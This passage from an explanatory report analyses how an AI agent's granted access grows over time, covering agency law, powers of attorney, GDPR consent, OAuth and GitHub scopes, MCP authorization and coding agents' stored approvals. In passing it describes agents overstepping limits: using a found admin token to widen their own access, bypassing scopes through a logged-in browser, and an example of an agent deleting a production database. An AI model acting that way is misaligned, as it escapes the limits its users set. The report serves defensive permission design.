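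If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. A bookkeeper who once heard the user say that staff matters are private could not later argue that "the client folder" literally includes any staff files in it.

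Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of someone who agrees to drive a package across the country. The driver may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf because the trip requires it. An agent hired to buy first-edition books may likewise sign a purchase contract, but not one that sends the principal's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. In a similar case from 2018, the court held that an attorney whose work was tax and estate planning had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital's admission papers.

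New invoices and receipts in the folder are easy cases under this test, because nobody can prepare accounts without them. The personnel letter is harder, and the answer may change as the bookkeeper learns what it contains. Opening a file with an uninformative name is probably reasonable, but once the first lines show that it concerns somebody's conduct at work, the bookkeeper should normally stop. Even if the bookkeeper had authority to read the letter, section 8.05 forbids using or communicating the principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes, so the bookkeeper could not send it to a client who asked for it.

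Whether the bookkeeper is authorized to use the second bank account depends on what kind of account it is. If it is a savings account for the same business, the annual accounts would be wrong without it. If the user opened it jointly with a spouse for household bills, a reasonable bookkeeper would leave it alone, even though the login shows both accounts on the same page. In software terms, the bookkeeper has permission to access both accounts but may be authorized to use only one. Researchers have borrowed this standard of reasonable understanding for a benchmark of AI agents.

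### When authority ends without a message from the user

Section 3.09 covers two ways for authority to end. It can end as the agent and principal agreed. A bookkeeper hired only to prepare the annual accounts, for example, would lose authority in April, when the accounts were finished. It can also end when circumstances change and the bookkeeper "should reasonably conclude" that the principal would not agree to any more work, for example because the principal has hired a replacement or sold the business.

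The word "should" means that the bookkeeper cannot keep the authority by ignoring obvious signs. But the authority remains if no reasonable bookkeeper could have noticed the change. An express revocation likewise takes effect only when the agent has notice of it.

The arrival of one confidential letter is little reason to think the user no longer wants the accounts done. Section 3.09 would therefore not end the bookkeeper's authority over the other files, and section 2.02 would determine whether that authority covers the letter. An all-or-nothing permission for the folder cannot exclude the letter while still allowing access to the other files.

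Under section 3.11, an agent whose authority has ended can keep "apparent authority", the power to bind the principal in dealings with someone who reasonably believes that the agent still has authority. A client who has dealt with the bookkeeper since March may have no reason to think that anything changed in April. A token creates a cruder version of the same problem, since a mailbox service accepts it until it expires or somebody cancels it. A user who tells the assistant that the job is over therefore also has to cancel its access at the service.

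### Property that the user acquires later

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorizes another to handle their affairs. Under section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for American states, this authority applies to property that the principal has when signing "or acquires later". The Utah Legislature enacted the rule in those words. In this report's terms, such a document is a grant by description.

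The rule makes sense because many powers of attorney stay in force after the principal loses mental capacity and can no longer approve each new account or inheritance. A power that covered only the property listed on the day of signing would become less useful when the family needed it most.

If the user had signed a power of attorney with general authority over banking, it would clearly cover the second account. The holder could do much more than view the account, because a short phrase such as "banks and other financial institutions" brings in a long statutory list of powers, including withdrawing and borrowing money. Whether the holder would have good reason to read the letter depends on the subject of the power. General authority over a business includes dealing with its employees, so its holder might have good reason to read a letter about one of them, while a holder with authority only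 over bank accounts would not.

The Act lets the holder make gifts, change who benefits from a pension or insurance policy, or delegate the authority only if the document expressly says so. The drafters required this because these actions could put the principal's property and inheritance plans at risk. The holder must also follow the principal's reasonable expectations where the holder knows them, and the document cannot remove that duty. A power of attorney does not end just because time has passed, but it does end once its purpose is accomplished.

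A designer could use this combination for an AI assistant, which might view each new account automatically but need explicit approval before its first payment or before it gives a helper access. Using the broad coverage alone would be risky. Someone who signs a power of attorney has usually chosen a person they trust, who can be sued for abusing it. Clicking "connect your account" is much weaker evidence that the user wanted to include everything they would ever own.

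### Consent for one purpose

Agency law and powers of attorney mainly concern the user's own affairs, but the personnel letter is about someone else. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people described in personal data, whoever owns the folder. An organization needs at least one of six legal bases to use that data, and consent is one of them. Article 4 requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and Article 6 requires it to be given for one or more specific purposes. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful.

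The default for consent is therefore the opposite of the one for powers of attorney, which cover a new account unless the document excludes it. Consent does not cover a new purpose unless the organization asks for it, but the GDPR does not require fresh consent for every new file. If a client agreed to the use of their invoices for preparing accounts, that consent may well cover an invoice that arrives in June.

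The rule matters more when an assistant finds a new use for old access. Suppose it notices that the original 40 files could also help it predict which clients will pay late. It needs no new software permission or files, but the purpose has changed. If the user relied on the clients' consent for the bookkeeping, the predictions need new consent or another legal basis. If the user relied on a different basis for the bookkeeping, Article 6 lists factors for judging whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, including the link between the purposes, the context in which the organization collected the data, how sensitive the data are and the possible consequences for the people concerned. A reminder about an unpaid invoice is close to bookkeeping, but selling the predictions to a lender would be very hard to defend.

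The user's click cannot count as consent from the eight new contacts, who never agreed to anything. The assistant may still be allowed to use their addresses, because a business can often rely instead on a contract with the person, or on its own legitimate interests if the person's interests do not outweigh them. The business may have to tell the contacts how it uses their data. The GDPR exempts individuals who use data for purely personal or household activities, such as keeping a family address book, but this exemption would not cover a user who is running a business. The employee in the letter has the same protection as the contacts, and stricter rules apply if the letter discusses the employee's health.

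Somebody must also be able to prove which purpose the assistant was serving. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, explains why this is difficult. The GDPR makes the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data, responsible for demonstrating compliance. But one agent may combine a model, a harness, stored memories and outside tools from several suppliers, and legal roles do not fit that arrangement neatly. Researchers have not yet settled how oversight duties should change when somebody connects an agent to a new tool. Better records would help, but a log detailed enough to show why the assistant opened the letter may compromise privacy by revealing what was in it.

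### When the website objects

A user can authorize an assistant only within the limits of the user's own rights, and the company that runs a website may dispute the extent of those rights. The leading American case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional assistant can shop on Amazon with the user's account. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products could not use the store, and repeated the objection afterwards.

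Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, canceled the injunction in an opinion by Judge Smith (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, 2026).

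Amazon argued that the assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity replied that its computers never connected to Amazon's, and compared the assistant to the Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. The court largely agreed with Perplexity, because the statute punishes a person who gains access and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence so far, it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the tool's help. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

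This victory for users is limited because the court decided who was accessing the computers, not whether a user's permission can override a website's refusal. In a 2016 case, the same court held Power Ventures, a company that sent messages through Facebook with users' consent, liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. Before Facebook objected, Power Ventures could reasonably have thought that the users' consent was enough. Smith distinguished the 2016 case because the court had assumed access without discussing it. The 2026 opinion does not decide what would happen if Perplexity exercised more control over the assistant, and it does not prevent Amazon from restricting agents through its terms of service.

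Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes Amazon calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate the conditions its customers accepted.

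Amazon says shopping agents should identify themselves and respect a store's decision not to take part, as delivery apps do with restaurants. It also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. Both sides have a reasonable case. A store has to deal with the security risks and mistaken orders that an agent brings, but a store that also sells its own AI products has a commercial reason to keep rivals out. As a result, an assistant's access can shrink overnight even though the user has changed nothing.

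### Common ground and hard cases

None of these rules treats the ability to open something as proof of a right to use it. Under agency law, authority depends on the principal's objectives, a power of attorney ends when its purpose is accomplished, and consent under the GDPR is given for a specific purpose. Their different defaults can be reconciled because the rule for powers of attorney concerns new property and the GDPR rule concerns new uses. An assistant could follow both by accepting new bank statements for the annual accounts and asking before using any statement, old or new, for anything else.

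Somebody still has to decide what the purpose was. If the user wrote "help with my business", nearly everything in the folder is arguably relevant. A narrow purpose can be unclear too. If the personnel letter mentions a severance payment that belongs in the annual accounts, the bookkeeper needs the amount but not the background, and a sensible bookkeeper would probably ask the user for the figure. The Restatement's test depends on what a reasonable person would understand from such facts, and courts have not settled what software should reasonably be expected to notice.

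## What OAuth scopes and platform permissions cover by design

An online service checks the assistant's token at every request and either returns the file or refuses, rather than relying on the assistant to judge which files to leave alone, as a good bookkeeper would. What the permission a user granted on 1 March covers in June therefore depends on how the platform's designers defined it. A single word in their documentation, such as "all" or "only", often makes this clear.

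### From the consent screen to the file

When the assistant connects to the user's online files through OAuth, the process usually has five steps:

1. Request: the assistant's software opens the user's browser at the authorization server, the part of the service that issues tokens. The web address identifies the application and lists the scopes it wants. A scope is a text label for a kind of access.
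2. Consent: the service describes those scopes in ordinary language, and the user approves or refuses.
3. Code: the browser returns to the application with a temporary code. The application sends the code to the authorization server along with a secret that it created for this request, so that a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
4. Tokens: the authorization server returns an access token and often a refresh token, which the application can later exchange for new access tokens.
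5. Call: the application attaches the access token to each request for data, and the service checks it before answering.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data, prescribes the same sequence for tools that an agent uses over the web.

The user takes part only when approving access. Access tokens often expire quickly, but Google's guide *Using OAuth 2.0 for Web Server Applications* recommends "offline" access, which lets an application refresh its token without asking the user again. If each token lasts an hour, one approval on 1 March can produce more than 2,000 access tokens by 1 June. The short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but the user's grant remains in force after each token expires.

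Most OAuth scopes are grants by description and don't identify particular files. Google defines a scope as a string containing the name of one of its applications, the kind of data and the level of access. For example, the scope `documents.readonly` lets an application see all of the user's Google Docs documents. In the notation used earlier, the scope is the test G, and the service applies it to whatever resources exist at the time of each call.

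An email scope can permit much more than the user had in mind. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* describes `gmail.send` as permission to send messages without reading or changing the mailbox. The scope doesn't restrict recipients, so a user who approves it because they want the assistant to write to 12 contacts has let the assistant write to anyone with an email address. The limit of 12 exists only in the user's instructions or in the harness, so Google's servers can't enforce it.

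### A new file under two Google scopes

Google offers developers both kinds of grant for files. The `drive` scope covers everything in the user's Google Drive and lets the application do whatever the user can do there, including deleting and sharing files. The `drive.file` scope covers only files that the user opens or creates with the application.

Suppose the user approved the `drive` scope on 1 March, and on 20 May a colleague saves the personnel letter in the client folder. That night the assistant lists the folder, finds the letter and downloads it. The assistant's token is valid and its scope covers the whole Drive, so Google's server allows the download without contacting the user.

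Under `drive.file`, the user selects the 40 files on 1 March in the Google Picker, a window that shows the contents of the user's Drive. Google runs the window, so the application does not learn about files the user leaves unselected. When the letter arrives in May, the assistant has no access to it. Even if the assistant finds a link to the letter in an email and requests the file, it gets an error.

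A developer reported this error in *drive.file scope*, a forum thread started by Wells (2019). The message was "File not found", which the developer called the typical response when a script lacks access. An assistant that gets this message cannot easily tell whether the file is forbidden or missing, so a well-designed harness should tell the user that either is possible instead of reporting that the letter does not exist.

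The user can add the letter later. In November 2024, Google Workspace's *New file picker method for pre-selecting Google Drive files coming soon* announced a way for an application to open the picker at specific files. The assistant can ask for a file by name, but it gets access only if the user selects the file. Adding the 24 ordinary client papers takes the user a little time and gives them a chance to leave the letter out.

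Files that the application creates are an exception, because `drive.file` covers them automatically. The scope therefore covers a list of approved files plus any file that fits a description, in this case "created by the application". If the assistant writes three summaries between March and June, it can open 43 files, and nobody has to approve the extra three. This is usually harmless, since the assistant wrote the contents, but it becomes riskier if a colleague later pastes salary figures into one of the summaries. The same can happen to any of the original 40 files, because access to a file includes whatever people add to it.

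The effect of picking a folder is less clear. In the 2019 thread, Eric Koleda of Google said that `drive.file` did not give an application access to the files inside a selected folder. Google now documents an option for selecting folders in the picker for desktop and mobile applications, and its description of the scope mentions folders as well as files. A developer should test this before relying on the old answer. If selecting the client folder also gives access to its contents, a user who meant to share only listed items has made a grant by description, which covers whatever is in the folder.

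The list also doesn't expire on its own. Steven Bazyl, another Google employee, explained in the thread that authorization belongs to the application, not the token, so each new token works for every file the user has authorized so far. An assistant that received six files for the annual accounts in March and ten for a tax question in May can open all 16 in June. `drive.file` prevents growth by arrival, except for the assistant's own files, but does little to prevent growth by persistence.

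Google pushes developers towards the narrower scope. It classes `drive` as "restricted", so an application that requests it needs extra verification, plus a security assessment if it stores or transmits the data on servers. `drive.file` needs only basic verification. Google's reviewers may also tell a developer to drop a broad scope that the application's features don't need, and they reject requests for scopes that only a future feature would use.

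These rules work best for applications with a narrow job, such as editing one document. An assistant designed to search all of a user's files can reasonably request broad access. Google accepts `drive.readonly`, which lets an application read every file but change none, if the application has a good reason not to rely on users selecting individual files. General-purpose assistants are therefore the most likely to hold grants that grow.

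Google's `drive.scripts` scope can also produce growth by connection. It lets an application modify the scripts (small programs) that a user has stored in Drive. Google warns that the application could change a script that already has access to Gmail and make it send emails on the user's behalf. The user might approve only script editing, but the application could then send email through permissions the scripts already had.

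### Repositories, including those the application creates

GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories, separates what an application may do from where it may do it, while a Google scope usually combines the two. A GitHub App is an outside program with its own identity on the site. An owner who installs one approves permissions such as reading code or editing issues. If the app requests access to repositories, the owner also chooses between "All repositories" and "Only select repositories", according to GitHub.

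Suppose an owner has ten GitHub repositories in March and gives an app access to all of them. By June the owner has 14, one of which the app created. If the owner granted access to all repositories, the app can reach all 14. If the owner selected the original ten individually, the app can reach 11, because GitHub automatically adds repositories that the app creates.

This exception is practical because an app that could not open a repository it created would be of little use. But again, the repository's contents can change. A coding agent might create a repository for a test in March, and a colleague might start storing customer data in it in May. The agent would still have access, although the owner never selected that repository.

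According to GitHub, the app cannot add other repositories to the selection with its own tokens, because the command for adding one does not accept them and requires a person with administrator rights over that repository. This resembles Zhang and Zhang's condition that expanding an agent's access should depend on evidence that the agent cannot produce. However, the command does accept an older kind of personal access token, which some programmers keep on their computers. A coding agent that found one belonging to an administrator could use it to add repositories to its own selection.

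GitHub also supports the attenuation described earlier. It gives each installed app tokens that expire after an hour and by default reach every repository in the installation. The developer can request a narrower token, restricted to as many as 500 named repositories and to some of the app's permissions. No token can exceed what the owner approved. An agent fixing a bug in one repository could receive a token for that repository alone.

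The arrangement has two limitations. First, the developer decides whether to request the weaker token, and an owner looking at the settings page would see only the maximum access allowed. Second, if the owner chose all repositories, that maximum grows with each new repository.

GitHub is stricter about new kinds of action. If a developer wants an app that reads code to change it too, GitHub asks each account's owner to approve the new permission. GitHub states that the old permissions stay in place if the owner does nothing. As an account grows, GitHub may therefore ask its owner about every new kind of access but not about new repositories.

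When a GitHub App acts on behalf of a user, it can do only what both the app's permissions and the user's permissions allow. If the app has write permission but the user can only read a repository, the app can only read it too. If the user is later promoted and gains write access to that repository, the app can write there as well, even though its settings and the list of repositories haven't changed.

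### How separate approvals add up

With incremental authorization, an application asks for each scope when the user first needs the feature that depends on it, instead of asking for every scope at the start. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* recommends this because people find it hard to understand a long list of requests from an application they have barely used. If an application asks for several scopes at once, Google lets the user approve some and refuse others, but the user has to accept or reject scopes used only for signing in as a group.

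Suppose the assistant asks for `drive.readonly` in March and `gmail.send` in May. If its May request includes the setting `include_granted_scopes=true`, the new token covers both:

scopes of the new token = scopes granted before ∪ scopes granted now.

Google recommends the setting so developers do not have to manage several tokens. It gives the application only scopes the user has approved. But together, the two approvals let the assistant email any file in the Drive to anyone, which neither scope allowed alone.

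The user may never see that combination on one screen. A 2020 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, recommends that authorization servers distinguish scopes the user has already granted from new ones on the consent screen. Servers typically hide the granted scopes or at least mark them as approved. This keeps the screen short and draws attention to what is new. But a user who sees only "send email" in May has no reminder that the assistant can also read everything in the client folder, including the personnel letter.

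A developer could instead keep two tokens, one for reading files and one for sending messages, and give each to a different part of the harness. That helps only if the parts are separate, because an agent that can use both tokens can still send the letter.

Removing a scope takes more work than adding one. Google tells developers who want to replace a broad scope to revoke the user's existing token, or the application's access altogether, and ask for consent again. The user gets a new refresh token with only the narrower scopes. If the developer revokes the token while the user is away, background work fails until the user returns. Developers of assistants that run overnight therefore have a practical reason to leave old scopes in place.

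### When more people can see the answers

Scopes control what data an agent can fetch, but not who reads what it writes. South (2025) gives an example in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards built on OAuth. A chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a chat channel, and the agent uses the officer's permission to read salary data. Some people in the channel aren't allowed to see that data, but the agent might reveal it to them because the service checks only whether the officer is allowed to see it.

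This can happen without any new file. Suppose the channel has three directors in March, all of whom may see salaries. In June, an analyst who may not see them joins and asks about the staff budget. The agent's scopes, the salary file and the officer's intentions haven't changed, but an answer that includes salaries, which was fine in March, would now leak them to the analyst.

One possible rule is to let the agent use only information that everybody in the channel may see. If A(t) is the set of people in the channel at time t, the agent may use

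⋂ { what m may see : m in A(t) }.

Under this rule, each new member can only reduce what the agent may use. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) proposes working out this overlap before the agent retrieves anything, so the salary file never reaches the model. This is safer than filtering the finished answer, because a summary can reveal a salary without containing the text a filter looks for. Kolhe works on agent security products at the identity company Okta, and so has a commercial interest in the approach.

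The rule has drawbacks. A single visitor from outside the company could limit the agent to sharing public information, and the officer would have to ask about salaries in a private conversation. The rule also depends on correct records of what each person may see. And if the chat service shows old messages to new members, somebody who joins in June could scroll up and read an answer that passed the check in March. To prevent this, the agent would have to keep sensitive answers out of any channel that might later gain members, or the service would have to hide those answers from new members.

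South writes that finer rules about people and resources can help, but every implementation runs into complications. OAuth came from a setting where one person lets one application use part of their access. As of October 2025, no popular protocol supported agents that serve a whole group.

### Contacts, bank accounts and the usual defaults

Phones and bank-linking services can also define access by a list or by a description. Since iOS 18, released in 2024, Apple has let users share selected contacts with an application instead of the whole address book. If the user saves a new contact later, the application can't see it until the user adds it to the selection. An assistant limited to the 12 contacts that existed on 1 March would not see the eight new ones, while an assistant with full access would see all 20.

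This permission covers reading the address book, not writing to people. If one of the eight emails the user and the assistant can read the mailbox, the assistant can find the address there. To restrict whom the assistant writes to, the user needs a limit on sending, which neither the contact permission nor `gmail.send` provides.

Plaid, which connects applications to bank accounts, lets users choose which accounts to share. It can also notify developers when a new account appears under an existing login. The application can then send the user back to the selection screen to decide whether to share the new account. Banks control parts of this process, so the user's experience can differ between banks.

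Under a grant by list, the assistant may not know what it is missing, so the annual accounts could leave out a new business savings account and still look complete. A notice of this kind fixes that by letting the assistant ask about the second account without first seeing its balance. The user with the joint household account can decline.

Google's and GitHub's documentation implies the following defaults for files, email and code.

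| Platform | Grant | What happens to a new item | Does the user get a choice at that point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | `drive` | The grant covers a new file | No |
| Google Drive | `drive.file` | A new file stays outside until the user opens or picks it with the application | Yes |
| Google Drive | `drive.file`, for a file the application creates | The grant covers the file | No |
| Gmail | `gmail.readonly` | The grant covers a new message | No |
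| GitHub | All repositories | The grant covers a new repository | No |
| GitHub | Only select repositories | A new repository stays outside until somebody with the necessary rights adds it | Yes |
| GitHub | Only select repositories, for one the app creates | The grant covers the repository | No |

A new item stays outside the permission only if the user selects items one at a time and the application didn't create the new one. None of these permissions distinguishes an ordinary client document from a letter about somebody's conduct, because the platforms sort items by location, type of data or creator. A list of selected items excludes the letter only because the user chooses what goes on it.

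### What newer standards add

Three additions to OAuth could narrow an agent's access. Each deals with a different part of the problem.

Resource indicators, defined in the IETF standard RFC 8707, tie a token to the server where the application intends to use it. A resource here is usually a whole service, not a single file. An agent that wants to use a tool server at `https://mcp.example.com` includes that address when it requests the token, and a server at any other address should reject the token.

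Restricting a token to one server stops one form of growth by connection. Suppose the assistant sends its token to a calendar tool, and the tool's operator tries to use it to open the user's files on another server. The file server refuses the token because it was issued for a different server. The MCP specification requires applications to name the intended server in a resource indicator. It also requires tool servers to accept only tokens issued for them and forbids them to pass on any others.

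The agent can still access new files on the right server, and old files after the job is over. A tool server may also have its own credentials for the services behind it. South notes that MCP's authorization rules cover the connection between the agent's software and the tool server, while the next connection, such as from the tool server to GitHub, often relies on custom code. The file with the invoicing password is similar because the agent would log in to the portal with the password instead of its token.

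MCP requires applications to send the indicator whether or not the authorization server supports it, which suggests that some servers do not. Authorization is also optional in MCP, so a tool server can follow the rest of the protocol without any of these checks.

Rich authorization requests, in RFC 9396, replace or supplement scopes with structured data. Instead of asking for a scope such as "read accounts", an application can send a request like this:

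`{"type": "account_information", "actions": ["read_balance"], "identifier": "account-1"}`

Each service defines its own types and decides what the fields mean. This request names one account, so it is a grant by list and would still exclude the second account in June. The consent screen could also show the user exactly which account the assistant is asking to use, which is not possible with a general scope.

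However, the format does not require developers to be specific. A developer could enter "all accounts" or the name of a folder, and the grant would grow as it does under a scope. Unless the service adds a time limit, the assistant keeps its access to the named account after it finishes the annual accounts. The format does not resolve growth by interpretation either, because an agent with permission to pay an invoice may still pay it when the user only asked for a draft.

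Services have to build support for each type of request, which takes more work than publishing a few scopes. MCP's July 2026 specification does not list RFC 9396 among the standards its authorization rules are based on, so an agent that connects to tools through MCP cannot count on being able to make such a request.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as South describes it, is an example of how a detailed grant might work for agents. The user's instruction becomes a signed record, and the user then signs an approval for a specific purchase. If the user has authorized a task in advance, the agent can produce the purchase approval itself, provided the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the signed instruction. When the user approves the specific purchase, the arrangement resembles a grant by list with one item on it. Advance authorization is a grant by description, and its safety depends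 on how well the user described the purchases.

### Asking for more during a task

The third addition, step-up authorization, lets an agent start with little access and ask for more when it needs it. In the current MCP specification it works as follows:

1. The assistant has a token with the scope `files:read` and tries to save a change to a file.
2. The server refuses and replies that the operation needs `files:write`.
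3. The assistant's software sends the user back to the authorization server with a request for both scopes.
4. If the user agrees, the software gets a new token and tries the operation again.

The request includes both scopes because a program that replaces its old scope with a new one loses the earlier permission. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a program that could read employee records and asked for permission to change them. The new token allowed changes but not reading, so the next attempt to read failed. The program then asked for permission to read again and lost permission to make changes, a cycle that could continue forever. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, reports that under the July release, applications should keep the scopes they requested earlier.

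If an agent keeps its earlier scopes when it requests new ones, it avoids repeated authorization requests, but its access then tends to grow. An assistant given write access for one correction in April may still have it in June. MCP defines how to add a scope during a task but not how to give it up when the task is done.

Step-up authorization requires the user to decide before an agent gets a new kind of access. It can also catch some growth by interpretation. If the user asks for a draft and the assistant tries to send it, a server with separate scopes for drafting and sending can refuse, unless the user has already approved sending. But when the personnel letter arrives, the assistant already has `files:read`, so no scope is missing and the user isn't asked.

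WorkOS, which sells login software, gives a more serious example. A user grants an agent an administrator's scope while connecting a server, and three hours later the agent calls a command that deletes a production database. The scope is sufficient and the token is valid, so the call proceeds. MCP has no standard way for the server to require that a person confirm the deletion first. The server's operator can build such a check, but agents' software may not be able to respond to it.

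How much access the agent starts with depends largely on the server's developer. The application should request the scopes the server says are needed or, if the server doesn't specify any, every scope on its published list. Under MCP, that list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but if the developer publishes every available scope, the agent can have full access from the first day and never need to ask for more.

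Software has been slow to support step-up consent. In February 2026, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) reported that Cursor, a popular code editor with an AI agent, offered no way to approve an extra scope during a session. Users had to log out and go through consent again. The official MCP toolkit for the Ruby programming language added support in June with *Re-run OAuth flow on 403 insufficient_scope (step-up)* (koic, 2026). According to the note on that change, operations that needed a further scope had failed until then. Repeated failures of this kind give developers an incentive to request broad scopes at the start.

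The user may also be asleep or in a meeting when the assistant needs an answer. South recommends an existing OpenID standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, for this situation. The assistant sends a request to the user's phone explaining what it wants to do, and continues with other work while it waits. This would suit the new client papers, since few of them are urgent. However, if the assistant sends a request for every file, users may start approving without reading. This is also a reason services do not ask people to renew every consent each week.

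To limit persistence, South suggests credentials that work only for a fixed number of operations. An assistant that needs to read 40 files could receive a credential for 50 reads, which leaves some room for mistakes. The credential would stop working after the 50th read, even if the user forgot to cancel it. It would not control which files the assistant reads, so the letter could be one of the 50. An expiry date would still be useful, because an assistant that finished the job after 42 reads would have eight left.

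### Agents that do not use scopes

All these protections depend on the agent making its requests through an interface that checks tokens, but many tools run on the user's own computer instead. MCP's guidance for tools that communicate directly with the agent's software on the same machine is to take credentials from the local environment rather than use MCP's OAuth process. Such a tool has ambient authority over whatever those credentials can reach. If the computer stores a key to all 14 repositories, the tool can access all 14, even if the owner selected only ten on GitHub's settings page.

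Agents that operate a web browser avoid scopes in a different way. South points out that they work through the same pages as the user and bypass the controls that services apply to other programs. Suppose a user declines to give an assistant the `drive` scope but lets it use a browser already logged in to Google Drive. The assistant can open the client folder and click on the personnel letter, and Google may be unable to tell that click from the user's own.

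## How coding agents store and reuse a user's approvals

Many of the agents that run on a user's own computer are coding agents, which edit files and run commands. No outside service checks a token before such an agent starts a program or deletes a file, so the harness has to determine whether to ask the user first. Asking about every command would constantly interrupt the user. Harnesses therefore often let the user give a lasting approval instead of a one-time one, through an option labeled "always allow" or "don't ask again", for example.

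### From a click to a rule

Suppose the user also has a coding agent that looks after a few small programs for the client accounts. On 1 March the agent wants to run `python3 runner.py`, which adds up the unpaid invoices. The user reads the command, sees nothing wrong with it and chooses "don't ask again". Four things then happen:

1. The harness turns the command into a rule, keeping some of its details and dropping the rest.
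2. It saves the rule, either in a settings file or in memory until the session ends.
3. When the agent proposes another command, the harness compares it with the saved rules.
4. If a rule matches, the command runs. If none does, the harness asks the user.

Anthropic tells users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that the harness, not the model, enforces the permission rules, and that instructions in a prompt do not change what the harness allows.

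How much an approval covers depends mostly on how the agent turns the approved command into a stored rule. In Anthropic's example, Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, and the option for lasting approval reads "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any further text, so the rule covers more than the original command, though the user can see this before choosing the option.

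### What eight agents keep

In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used source code to determine how eight coding agents handle a user's approval. They started at the point where each agent's harness decides whether to ask, traced the data it uses back to the user's original answer, and noted which details were kept. They then checked the results on the running software by changing one detail of an approved action at a time to see whether the harness asked again.

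| Agent | What it stores | What a later action must match | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Rule that allows | Name of the tool | Later sessions |
| Gemini CLI | Rule that allows | Command root (the program's name) | Later sessions |
| Codex | Rule that allows | Command prefix (the opening words) | Later sessions, in any project |
| OpenCode | Rule that allows | Exact command | Later sessions, in the same project |
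| Cline | Setting | Category of action | Until the user changes it |
| Continue | Setting | Tool | Until the user changes it |
| OpenHands | Temporary allowance | — | The conversation |
| Aider | Refusal | The same question about the same thing | The session |

Only the first four agents turn a user's answer to an approval prompt into a rule that allows actions in later sessions. In Cline and Continue, the user chooses a setting in advance. Aider's "don't ask again" keeps a refusal in effect, so it can only reduce what the agent does. According to OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, an unofficial guide to several agents' code, Aider never writes that refusal to disk.

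When a user approves a command like `python3 runner.py`, Codex can store `python3 runner.py`, Gemini CLI stores `python3`, and Goose stores `shell`, the name of the tool that runs commands. Gemini CLI's rule therefore covers every Python program on the computer, including any that the agent writes later, and Goose's rule covers every command.

Zhang and colleagues give another example from Gemini CLI. The command `chmod 644 note.txt` lets the owner of a file edit it and everybody else only read it. The user sees the number and file name on the screen, but if they approve the command permanently, Gemini CLI stores only the word `chmod`. The rule then also matches `chmod 777 note.txt`, which lets everybody edit the file.

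The number of words in a rule doesn't reliably show how much it allows. A rule for `git status`, which reports the state of a project, allows very little however the command continues, but a rule for `python3`, which runs other programs, allows almost anything. Anthropic warns about the same problem with `devbox run *`, which approves whatever command comes after those two words. Codex can also store broad prefixes. In one case that Zhang and colleagues traced, the stored prefix was just `python3`.

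### What the vendors document

OpenAI's description of Codex agrees with the table. *Rules* explains that when a user allows a command in the terminal interface, Codex writes a rule to a file in the user's home folder so that it can run the command in future without asking. An allowed command also runs outside the sandbox, the restricted environment that normally limits what Codex's commands can touch. With a rule for `python3`, any Python program would run without Codex asking the user and without that restriction. OpenAI advises users to review the suggested prefix carefully, and the on-screen option shows it.

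In Gemini CLI, how far an approval extends also depends on the mode the user was in when giving it. Google's *Policy engine* lists four modes, from a read-only one for planning to one that approves everything. "Allow for all future sessions" applies to the current mode and every more permissive mode, so an approval given while planning applies in all four. Google treats this as an intentional choice to trust the tool everywhere, but the user could easily have approved it only because little can go wrong in a read-only mode. Google also warns that policies for a single project currently have no effect, so a user cannot rely on one to limit a rule to that project.

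goose's *Managing Tool Permissions* confirms that the shell counts as one tool, which the user can set to "Always Allow", "Ask Before" or "Never Allow". The guide recommends asking before system commands. Continue's *How to Customize Agent Mode* describes a similar choice for each tool and urges care with automatic approval for tools that do more than read.

Cline has a setting called "Execute safe commands". Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode* explains that the model itself marks each command as safe or as needing approval, with no fixed list of safe commands. If a new model marks more commands as safe, the agent can do more under the same setting without the user making a new choice. Zhang and Zhang's warning about evidence that an agent produces itself also applies to these labels.

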